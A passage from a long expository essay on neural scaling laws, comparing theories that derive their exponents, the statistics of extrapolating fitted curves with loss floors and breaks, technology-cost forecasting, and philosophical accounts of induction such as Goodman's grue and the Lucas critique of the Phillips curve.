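2. Tokens that are further apart have less to do with each other. The correlation between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−β). (This β is not the data exponent in Chinchilla's formula.)
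3. A sample of D tokens contains random noise proportional to 1/√D, and a model can learn from a correlation only if it stands out from the noise. The longest useful context, n*, is where the two are equal, so n* grows as D^(1/(2β)).
4. The model's loss is then close to the best possible loss for a context of length n*. Its distance from the floor is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which is D^(−γ/(2β)).

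The last step assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever is in the useful context. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by measuring the loss at short context lengths, and found that it fell faster than the overall loss. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for methods that only count word sequences.

They applied the formula to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The last row of the table follows from the predicted exponents.

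| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Text needed to halve the loss above the floor | × 42 | × 140 |

For TinyStories, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

The researchers then trained language models from scratch on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the errors, for all 8 points on the WikiText curve and for up to 10 of the first 12 on the TinyStories curve. They also plotted a separate loss curve for each context length. These curves looked very different, but rescaling the axes using γ and β brought them onto a single curve. This is a harder test than matching one slope, because the same two numbers have to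 line up all the curves.

The formula has no adjustable numbers, although measuring the quantities in it took some judgment. Nobody can find γ by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models and found similar values with several model designs, including some very different from the usual one. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that. They used the first power law because the useful contexts in their experiments fell within its range.

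The experiments were also small. With the most data, the useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Current frontier models train on trillions of tokens and can have contexts longer than 100,000 tokens, and the paper leaves open whether the theory still applies at that scale.

### One third, whatever the text

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, looked for the cause in the network. A language model gives every possible next token a score y, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

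pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + …)

To be nearly certain of one token, the model needs scores that are far apart. Call their typical spread s. Once s is large, most of the remaining loss comes from close calls, where the two best tokens have nearly equal scores. The share of close calls shrinks as 1/s, and so does the loss. Training changes s in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is 1/s² in size. If t is the training time, then

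ds/dt ∝ 1/s²

s ∝ t^(1/3)

L ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is the number of training steps, each weighted by its learning rate. The result holds only in a middle stage, when the scores have spread out but are still far from their final values. Within that stage, the details of the data affect the coefficient but not the exponent.

To test this on real models, the researchers used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They fitted each model's loss with a power law plus a constant, and the exponents were close to one third. After they subtracted the constants, the curves for models of different sizes nearly coincided. Another open family, OLMo, gave similar results.

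Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this law with two others from their group:

L = L₀ + c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

L₀ is the loss floor and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are coefficients.

- **Width, m,** is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. A network has to represent far more concepts than it has room to keep separate, so they interfere with one another, and the resulting error shrinks as 1/m.
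- **Depth, ℓ,** is the number of layers. Layers seem to make similar small corrections, so their errors partly average out, and the remaining error shrinks as 1/ℓ. In a simplified network, depth could also have given an exponent of 3, if the layers had acted as successive steps along a smooth path. Liu and Gore chose averaging because it fits measurements on real models.

A model of width m and depth ℓ has roughly N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, each grows as N^(1/3), and the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). When a model reads its training text only once, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so the data exponent is also one third. With both exponents equal to one third, the loss above the floor in Chinchilla's formula falls as C^(−1/6) when compute C is spent in the best way. Halving that loss takes 2⁶, or 64, times the compute, compared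 with about 50 times using Pearce and Song's exponent.

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at these values in their main fits. As a check, they also let the exponents vary in fits to Pythia, the Chinchilla experiments and a newer model family called Farseer.

| Models | Quantity | Predicted exponent | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Training time | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Chinchilla | Data | 0.33 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
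| Chinchilla | Width | 1 | 0.87 ± 0.06 |
| Chinchilla | Depth | 1 | 0.97 ± 0.20 |
| Farseer | Data | 0.33 | 0.349 ± 0.009 |
| Farseer | Model size | 0.33 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The results for time and data are impressive. The results for width and size are less so, because both miss the prediction by two or three times the stated error. Liu and Gore also left out 10 of the 245 Chinchilla points and 80 of the 404 Farseer points because they judged that those models had not trained long enough. That is reasonable in principle, since the theory covers only the later part of training. But they chose how many points to drop by minimizing the uncertainty of a fit that already assumed the predicted exponents, which could favour the theory.

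### The mechanism moves

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026) revised the explanation. The original theory placed the bottleneck in the output layer, which uses softmax to choose the next token. But attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets, also uses softmax. In the largest Pythia model, the output scores stopped spreading out late in training, while scores in some attention units kept spreading roughly as t^(1/3).

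The researchers then trained a small model to copy another model's output scores, using a loss that did not include the output softmax. The last part of the loss curve still followed the one-third law, so the output layer cannot be the only bottleneck, and attention is the more likely one. They also proved that the exponent stays the same for many different ways of measuring the loss, which explains how a bottleneck in the middle of a network can produce the same curve.

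The original paper had already reported that the output scores stopped spreading. It suggested that the network's parameters were changing direction instead of growing, but it could not derive the one-third law for that case. The agreement with Pythia's loss curve was real, but it was poor evidence about which part of the network was responsible, much as the hydrogen spectrum was poor evidence for Bohr's orbits. Measurements of the scores inside the network were better evidence.

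### Power laws from random walks

Both earlier ideas and Cagnetta's theory trace the power law in the loss to structure in the data, and the skills theory and Cagnetta's require a power law in the data itself. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov tested whether the data must contain a power law. They generated a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, took random walks through it, and trained small language models to predict each next step. Neither the network nor the walks contained a power law, but the loss still followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. For the curves of loss against amount of data, an exponential fit had about 24 times the squared error of a power-law fit.

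So a scaling law does not require power laws in the data. The exponents are far from one third, though. Liu and Gore could answer that their theory covers only sharply peaked predictions, whereas the walker typically had about a dozen equally likely next steps.

The researchers then trained models on more realistic data, using text generated from the frequencies of word pairs and text generated by small language models. The size exponent fell from 0.98 for the word-pair text to about 0.50 for the output of a two-layer model. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 for all of the generated text and for real text. These results fit neither theory well. Liu and Gore expect the size exponent to stay the same when the text changes, but it fell. Cagnetta's theory ties the data exponent to the text, but that exponent hardly changed.

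The size exponent also depended on how the network's initial values and learning rates were scaled. On real text, a different scaling raised it from about 0.35 to about 0.5. The models were small and saw at most 100 tokens of context, so large ones may behave differently. But when the same researchers refitted the Chinchilla data separately for each model size, they found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, averaging 0.41. A single exponent of one third may come partly from fitting one formula to all the models at once.

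### Can both theories be right?

Liu and Gore suggest that the theories describe different stages of training. Early on, a model's predictions are fairly flat and softmax is almost linear, so the structure of the text could set the exponent. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. Cagnetta's exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 do resemble those of early training.

This cannot be the whole answer, because the slower law should eventually set the limit. Cagnetta's exponent describes how well a model can do with a given amount of text when neither its size nor its compute limits it, and a model that reads the same text once should not do better. If the best possible loss above the floor falls only as D^(−0.15), a single reading cannot keep reducing it as D^(−1/3). For both theories to hold on the same text, either Cagnetta's curve must get steeper at larger scales, or the floor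 that Liu and Gore subtract must include some loss that more text would still remove.

The floor is also a problem for Cagnetta and colleagues. The September paper objects that they included a floor in their theory but ignored it when they analysed their data. Ignoring it tends to lower fitted exponents. Because this affects both γ and the measured loss curves, the predicted and measured exponents could agree even if both are too low.

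The disagreement extends to width. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives a law for a very simple language model that predicts each word from the one before. In this law, the effect of width depends on how much more often common words occur than rare ones, and the predicted curves closely match experiments on real text. Liu and Gore, by contrast, expect word frequencies to change mainly the coefficient.

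A good test would train one network design on several texts with very different values of γ and β, continuing until the network's predictions are sharply peaked. Artificial languages would help, because researchers can set the two numbers independently. Cagnetta's theory predicts a different exponent for each text, while Liu and Gore's predicts one third for all of them. With 100 times the data, the loss above the floor would fall to 22% of its starting value under the one-third law, but only to 43% with the exponent for TinyStories and 52% with the one for WikiText. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters would have to decide beforehand how to estimate the floor.

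Changing the network would also test the theories. If a design that does not need sharply concentrated attention still gave an exponent of one third, that would be strong evidence against the softmax explanation.

### No general prediction yet

No framework can yet reliably predict the exponents of neural scaling laws in advance across realistic settings, Simon, Kunin and colleagues concluded in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, their April 2026 review of the field. They compared these scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Hooke and Planck. They cited Cagnetta's work as progress towards predicting the exponents, and they expect a theory to solve the problem within ten years.

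They also wrote that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions, which conflicts with the one-third law. This is true of the exponents from Kaplan's group, but the corrected Chinchilla exponents, which allow for a floor, are both fairly close to one third. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives a better reason for doubt, which is that an exponent can change with how researchers prepare the data and with whether the network learns new internal features or mostly keeps the ones it started with.

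Work published since April has not changed the conclusion. Liu and Gore present their universal exponents as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and the attention result concerns only training time. Cagnetta's theory has passed tests on two small text datasets.

### What a derivation would add

As with Hooke's law, a derivation can show where the curve should stop holding. In Cagnetta's theory, the power law should break down when the useful context approaches the longest context the network accepts, because the network then can't use more data to learn from text further back. The amount of training text needed to reach this point grows as the maximum context length to the power 2β. Doubling that length should therefore increase the amount needed by a factor of about 3.4 for TinyStories and 3.7 for WikiText.

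A derivation would also help labs decide what to do when they run short of new text. On Liu and Gore's account, the number of training steps is the main limit once the text is varied enough, so a model could keep improving by training on the same text again. On Cagnetta's account, however, repeating the text cannot reveal correlations too weak to show up in it.

The theories also point to different ways to make the curve steeper. The September paper suggests building in some knowledge of which words matter, so that attention does not have to concentrate so sharply. Cagnetta and colleagues mention that a type of network common in image recognition can learn some artificial languages from less data than their theory suggests, so a better design for real language might exist too.

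Neither theory yet calculates the coefficients. Bohr derived both the form of Balmer's formula and its constant, whereas Liu and Gore still have to fit their constants to data. Their theory implies that the best number of tokens per parameter stays the same as compute grows, but it does not give that number. Their fits give about 60 ± 38 for Pythia, about 36 for the Chinchilla models and about 21 for Farseer. Even a lab that accepted the theory would still have to train a series of smaller models to find out how much text to use.

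## Can statistics tell which fitted curve will hold beyond its data?

Theories of neural scaling disagree partly because nobody knows exactly where the loss floor is. A made-up example shows how much its location matters. Each curve below could describe the loss of a series of AI models, where x is compute and the smallest model has x = 1.

| Curve | x = 1 | x = 10 | x = 100 | x = 1,000 | x = 1,000,000 |
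|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 + 1.2x^(−0.15) | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.23 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 + 1.5x^(−0.105) | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.42 | 2.23 | 1.85 |
| 3.0x^(−0.043) | 3.00 | 2.72 | 2.46 | 2.23 | 1.66 |

The top and bottom curves never differ by more than about 0.07, or 3%, from 1 to 1,000, but they differ by 0.3 at a million. The top curve has a floor of 1.8 and an exponent of 0.15. The bottom curve has no floor, so its exponent must be much smaller to produce the same flattening, and it keeps falling after the top curve has almost levelled off.

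The gap is much larger in compute. The bottom curve reaches a loss of 2.0 at x = 12,000, the middle one at 35,000 and the top one at 154,000. The bottom curve reaches a loss of 1.75 at about 280,000 and the middle one at 26 million, while the top curve never reaches it.

Real data can show that a floor exists, but its height is harder to determine. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that, for six models in the Pythia family, leaving out the floor made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times as large.

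Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured the problem by fitting Chinchilla's formula to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searching for other values of its five constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits.

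Some of this spread came from poor fitting, since the standard method's misfit was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting does not always remove the spread: on artificial data, two curves with misfits within 1% of the lowest possible still differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the range of forecasts from all the nearly best fits. Their algorithm divides the possible constants into boxes, works out the lowest misfit that any curve in each box could have, and discards the boxes where that misfit is too high. The resulting range is reliable if Chinchilla's formula has the right form, but it does not cover curves of any other form.

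### A narrow error bar in the wrong place

Suppose the top curve in the table is the true one, and a researcher measures it at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 with errors of about 2%. The researcher assumes there is no floor and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes. On average, the line gives 1.63 at a million, which is 16% too low. At the four measured points, it misses the true values by only about 1.2%, too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and measurement errors of 2% could easily hide that pattern.

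The forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, as *Small-Scale Experiments* explains, and the weights depend on how far each point is from the middle of the data and how far ahead the forecast goes. Here the weights on the logarithms of the four losses are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6. If the loss at x = 1,000 is 1% too high, the forecast will be 1.6% too high. Independent errors of 2% in each of the four measurements give the forecast a standard error of about 4%, so the true value is four standard errors from the forecast.

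If the researcher estimates a floor as well, the standard error rises to about 10%, which better reflects the uncertainty in the forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) draws a similar error band, which widens with the logarithm of the distance from the data, and notes that the band depends on the assumed floor and on the power law being right.

### Why a straight line is weak evidence

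Researchers have long identified power laws by looking for a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) showed that this method can go badly wrong. The paper studied how often values of different sizes occur, such as city populations, rather than how one quantity depends on another. Its tests therefore don't apply directly to neural scaling laws, but a straight line can be misleading there too.

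Samples of 100 values from three distributions all looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes, though only one of the distributions was a power law. Fitting a line to the histogram, the usual way of measuring the slope, was also unreliable. For 10,000 values from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, it gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5.

They recommend three steps instead.

1. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. Also estimate the size above which the power law begins, since few power laws hold for small values.
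2. Generate many artificial data sets from the fitted law and fit each one in the same way. If no more than 10% of them fit worse than the real data, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with other distributions by asking which makes the data more probable, and whether the difference is too large to be chance.

Passing the second step is weak evidence when there are few data, because samples of 100 values or fewer typically passed whichever of the three distributions they came from.

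Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. Seven failed the second step, including those for earthquakes, wildfires and personal wealth. The other 17 passed, but in most cases another distribution was also plausible. Only the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick* gave truly convincing support for a power law. The alternative that was hardest to rule out was the log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which the tests rejected for only one of the 24 data sets.

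Clauset and colleagues argue that the choice between two curves that fit equally well matters when someone extrapolates to rare events such as major earthquakes, because the two forecasts can differ enormously. Their third step also depends on which rival curves the researcher thinks of, as the tests of planetary spacing did.

### Akaike's criterion

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits the existing data better, so a good fit alone cannot justify adding them. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how large a penalty each extra number should carry. When the size of the measurement errors is known, his criterion is

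AIC = χ² + 2k

where k is the number of adjustable numbers, and χ² is the sum of the squared residuals after dividing each residual by the typical measurement error. The curve with the lowest AIC wins.

Suppose a curve of the right form is fitted to n measurements. The true curve would have an average χ² of n, because each measurement misses it by about one typical error. Fitting k numbers pulls the curve towards the noise, which lowers the average to n − k. If someone repeats the measurements at the same values of x, the noise will be different, and the fitted curve will have an average χ² of n + k. Adding the penalty of 2k to the original χ² therefore estimates the fitted curve's χ² on the new data.

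The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this result in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994) to argue that data can support one form of curve over another, because we can use the data to estimate each form's predictive accuracy. The traditional view was that data cannot indicate what form a curve should take, so the choice has to come from simplicity, background theory or prior probabilities. On Forster and Sober's account, simpler curves tend to predict better because they have less freedom to fit noise, so we don't have to assume that nature is simple.

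This is a good argument about new data from the same source. The derivation above assumes repeat measurements at the same values of x, so it guarantees nothing about values a thousand times larger. If the researcher's four measurements had errors of 3%, Akaike's criterion would on average give a slightly better score to the power law without a floor, even though the floor is real. That ranking is correct for repeat measurements at those four points, which the simpler curve predicts slightly better, but the curve's forecast for a million is still 16% too low. With errors of 1%, the criterion will usually detect the floor, because the floor already affects the data. It could not detect a change that begins at x = 10,000, beyond the data.

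A more direct test is to hold back the largest models, fit the curve to the rest and see how well it predicts them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this, and adds that the most useful law is the one that works at the scale where people will make decisions. In the example, with no measurement error, a power law fitted to the first three points is off by less than 1% at each of them but by 4% at the fourth, so the test makes the curve's fault easier to see. But it covers only a tenfold extrapolation, and the forecast for a million needs a thousandfold one.

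### Curves with bends

Some scaling curves don't follow a single power law even after subtracting a floor. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws together. With one bend, or "break", it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The floor is a. The exponent is c₀ well below x = d, where the last factor is almost 1, and c₀ + c₁ well above it. f sets how gradually the exponent changes. Each further break multiplies the power law by another such factor and adds three more numbers to fit.

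With enough breaks, the formula could fit almost any smooth curve, so Caballero and colleagues were right to judge it by its predictions for points they had held back. It was the most accurate of five formulas on 69% of the image recognition tasks and 75% of the language tasks. It can also describe a score that gets worse before it gets better, which the other four cannot. In one case it extrapolated accurately to more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fit. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) takes a similar approach to several inputs at once, and includes an accurate forecast in which more than one input was about ten times beyond the data.

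These extrapolations succeeded, but they generally depended on data from around the break. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than 1,000 runs for each amount of training data. The break came at about 415 examples, where the curve became much steeper. They could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit included models trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation with no noise, they needed data up to 415, almost exactly where the break was.

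The formula shows why. With c₁ = 1 and a sharp break (f = 0.1), the last factor lowers the part of y above the floor by only 0.01% at half the scale of the break, but by 50% at twice that scale. The first effect is too small to detect in any realistic experiment. A gradual break (f = 1) is much easier to detect early, because it already lowers that part of y by 9% at a tenth of the break's scale. Fitting the formula may therefore predict how a gentle bend will continue, but it can't reveal a sharp one that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues say that no method can currently extrapolate past such a break.

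*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that forecasts should include uncertainties rather than give only a single best curve. A Bayesian forecast can allow for bends that have not yet appeared in the data, but only if the forecaster assumes beforehand how common such bends are. One way to estimate this is to check how often many earlier trends bent.

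### Forecasting the past

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. Their method, hindcasting, is to pretend to be at some date in the past, fit a curve to the earlier data only, and compare its forecasts with what happened next. They tested six formulas. The two main ones were

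Moore: cost = B·e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B·x^(−w)

When Moore's law is extended to other products, their cost falls exponentially over time t. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost falls as a power of x, the total number of units produced so far. People often explain Wright's pattern as learning by doing.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin. With either law, errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. For example, Nagy and colleagues used home solar data up to 2009 to forecast electricity costs of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was a factor of about 2 in either direction for 2020 and more than 5 for 2030.

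The two laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially. If production x grows as e^(gt), then eliminating t from Moore's formula gives Wright's, with w = m/g. For example, if cost falls by about 10% a year while production grows by about 35% (m = 0.1 and g = 0.3), cost also falls by about 21% every time production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar one in the same direction.

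But Wright's law predicts that a government could lower costs by paying for twice as much production, while Moore's law predicts that this would have no effect. Data from years when production kept growing exponentially cannot show which prediction is right, however many technologies they cover.

Hindcasting also gave some support to simple formulas. One of the six formulas, a combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted the existing data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Overfitting clearly hurt the extrapolation here, though Akaike's theorem does not imply that it will.

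### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. A simple trend line treats each departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which every surprise permanently shifts the starting point for later years. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + noise

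where μ is the average yearly change and K is the typical size of the noise. The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The error then has two parts.

- **New surprises.** Each future year adds noise with variance K², which comes to K²τ after τ years.
- **A wrong slope.** The estimate of μ has variance K²/m. Its error grows in proportion to τ, so it adds K²τ²/m.

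The total variance is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

with a correction when the forecaster must also estimate K from only a few years. With m = 5, the typical error before this correction grows from 1.1K after one year to 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. Once the forecast goes further ahead than the m years behind it, the uncertain slope matters more than new surprises.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies with 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years, each based on just six years of data. The errors grew with time as the formula predicted, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as independent noise would produce. A year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. They allowed for this with one extra number, 0.63, for all the technologies. They chose it to match the size of the errors, so that match is not independent evidence. It is more impressive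 that one number worked over 20 forecast horizons.

Their forecast for solar panels starts from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, which had been falling by about 10% a year, with a K of 0.15. Over 17 years the expected change in the logarithm of the price is −1.7, which gives about $0.15 per watt in 2030. With the extra allowance, the standard error is about 1.03, so the typical error is a factor of 2.8 either way. The probability that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is then about 5%, compared with about 1% without the allowance.

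The choice of technologies may make the past look more predictable than it was. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies but dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster midway through that period could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results are not sensitive to which data they include, but their error bars are still based only on technologies whose costs clearly fell.

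Other tests give mixed results. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, describes a forecast of processor transistor counts for 2014 to 2018 whose error range covered every actual value. It also describes a 2021 comparison of forecasting methods for six energy technologies, in which costs tended to fall faster than any of the methods had predicted. At long horizons, Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts tended to be slightly too low.

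### What the error bars assume

Error bars estimated from many technologies are more trustworthy than those estimated from a single curve, because the data include times when a trend changed. Farmer and Lafond assumed that future changes would be about as large and as common as past ones, so they didn't need to explain why trends change. Researchers could try the same with neural scaling laws by collecting past forecasts and their errors, although few published forecasts cover a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

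Assuming that the next case will resemble earlier ones is itself an extrapolation. A forecaster can use statistics to estimate how wide the error bars should be if the pattern continues, or if it breaks about as often as similar patterns have. But the existing records would be the same even if the next change were going to be much larger. The philosopher Nelson Goodman turned this difficulty into a riddle. When several distributions fit equally well, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a mechanism or another non-statistical reason to prefer one.

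## What justifies projecting a regularity into new conditions?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same observations can support incompatible predictions. An object is grue if it is examined before some future date t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If we only count instances, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after t will be blue.

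Goodman argued that we can't prefer "green" to "grue" just because only "grue" has a date in its definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise, so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no rule about grammar or definitions can pick out the right one.

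For every fitted curve, there are other curves that match it up to the largest measurement and then diverge. If a power law fits language-model losses measured up to 10²⁴ training operations, a curve that follows the same power law but goes flat at 10²⁵ fits them equally well. Some curves of this kind are right, even though they look contrived. A compressed coil spring follows Hooke's straight line only until its coils meet, and world population stopped following its hyperbolic growth curve in the 1990s.

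Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. When "green" and "grue" have equally good records, we should project "green" because people have made far more predictions with it. He thought it was a mistake to ask for a deeper justification. On his view, we justify rules of inference, even those of deductive logic, by adjusting the rules and the inferences we accept to fit each other.

Entrenchment may describe how people reason, but it doesn't explain why emeralds should fit our habits. It would also have favoured the straight line for the spring. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that facts about which words are entrenched are no easier to access than facts about which categories matter in nature. Goodman's rule also can't settle the choice between two well-entrenched rivals, such as a power law with a loss floor and one without.

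### Facts instead of rules

The philosopher John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences with the same logical form. The first is "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do," and the second is "Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do." The first is so safe that chemistry textbooks rely on it, but the second is a bad inference.

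The difference is that bismuth is an element, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, though some elements, such as sulphur, have several solid forms with different melting points. Norton thinks that every good inference from past cases depends on some fact of this kind about its own subject, rather than on a universal rule.

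This theory has the advantage of moving the risk from a rule, which is very hard to check, to a fact, which someone can investigate. Sometimes the facts leave almost no risk. Planck's energy steps fitted the measurements of heat radiation, but another hypothesis might have fitted them too. In the early 1910s Paul Ehrenfest and Henri Poincaré showed that, given assumptions about heat that physicists already accepted, the measurements required the steps.

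Hydrogen atoms, like samples of bismuth, are all alike, so Balmer's constant holds in a laboratory tube and in a distant star. Planetary systems are more like wax, since each has its own history. Neural networks fall somewhere in between. The models that one lab trains with one recipe have a lot in common, but "language model" covers many designs, datasets and training methods.

The usual objection is that the licensing facts need justification too. Worrall (2010) argues in *For universal rules, against induction* that Norton's local inferences depend on general principles, and that justifying those principles brings back the problem of induction. The bismuth inference, for example, relies on the principle that samples of an element generally have the same properties. That principle is broader than the claim about bismuth, and chemists learned it by generalising from samples.

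Norton answered in 2003 that tracing one fact back to others is ordinary science, though he admitted that he did not know where the chain ends. He later replaced the chain with a tangled network in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*. Scientists can provisionally adopt a fact they need and find the evidence for it afterwards. Results may also support one another in circles, which he thinks is often harmless.

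This is a good description of a mature science, but it won't persuade a sceptic who doubts the whole network at once. It is more useful to someone who accepts most of physics and chemistry and wants to know whether to trust one new curve. That person needs to find out which facts the curve depends on, and whether those facts will still be true in the new conditions.

### What happens when someone intervenes

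The philosopher James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), focuses on whether a relation still holds when someone deliberately changes one of its quantities, which he calls invariance under intervention. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring one, whereas hanging another weight on a spring does stretch it.

For Woodward, if we intervene on X to test its effect on Y, any effect on Y must come through X. Invariance under such interventions is a matter of degree. Hooke's law holds across many changes of weight but fails when the weight permanently deforms the spring. We can establish invariance without knowing the mechanism, as Hooke did by loading springs with weights in a scale pan.

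Neural scaling laws do better on this test than most of the curves in this history. Researchers can choose a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on, whereas nobody can move a planet to test the Titius-Bode law. But varying size doesn't always isolate its effect. Kaplan's group left some training settings unchanged across model sizes, and those settings suited some sizes better than others, so size also affected the loss through how well the settings suited it. Porian's group got a different rule partly by tuning the settings separately for each size.

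Sandra Mitchell, another philosopher of science, argues that every law depends on conditions that could have been different, and that laws differ in how stable those conditions are. The conservation of energy depends on conditions that have hardly changed since the early universe. Gregor Mendel's rule that a parent passes on either of its two copies of a gene with equal probability depends on how sex cells happen to form. That process evolved, and some genes bias it so that they are passed on more than half the time. Mitchell therefore sees no sharp line between real laws and mere generalisations. This means that for someone using a fitted curve, it is more helpful to ask what would have to change for the curve to stop working than whether it is a law.

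### The Phillips curve

Economists learned how much this matters from a curve that related wages to unemployment. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, used British data from 1861 to 1913. He sorted the years by their level of unemployment, averaged each group, and drew a curve through the six averages:

w = 9.638 × U^(−1.394) − 0.900

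Here w is the yearly percentage rise in wages and U is the percentage of workers without a job. The curve gives a rise of 2.8% when unemployment is 2%, and almost no rise when it is 5%. Phillips had reason to expect such a relationship, because employers bid up wages when workers are scarce, but this does not imply an exponent of −1.394.

Phillips's curve extrapolated well to later years. From 1925 to 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94%, for which the curve gives a wage change of −0.56% a year. The actual average was −0.60%. When Phillips compared wages with unemployment seven months earlier, the curve was within 0.2 percentage points of the actual wage change in every year from 1954 to 1957. He chose that delay after looking at the data, so the 1925–1929 test is better evidence.

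The curve also missed badly in some years. In 1951 wages rose by 10.5%, compared with 5.2% on the curve. Phillips attributed this to rapidly rising import prices, which did rise by more than 20% that year according to the trade statistics. This exception is easier to justify than the one for Mercury in the Titius-Bode law, because we can tell from an independent measurement when it applies.

The Phillips curve seemed to show that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Many histories blame a 1960 paper by Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow for this idea. Forder disputes this in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, finding that readers in the 1960s did not think the paper recommended inflation. But forecasters did build the trade-off into their statistical models of the economy, which implied that permanent inflation would keep unemployment permanently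 lower.

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why this could fail even if the curve fitted perfectly. Suppose that sellers can see the price of their own product but not the general level of prices. If their price rises more than they expected, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up. They assume that it is partly the first, so they produce more. Then

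output above its trend = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

where s measures how strongly sellers respond.

Suppose s is 0.5 and people have long expected 2% inflation. The formula becomes 0.5 × inflation − 1, and an economist who plots the data finds a stable line. On that line, 6% inflation puts output 2% above its trend. The government therefore aims for 6% every year, and at first the policy works. But once people expect 6%, the formula becomes 0.5 × inflation − 3, and output returns to its trend while inflation stays at 6%.

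The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model

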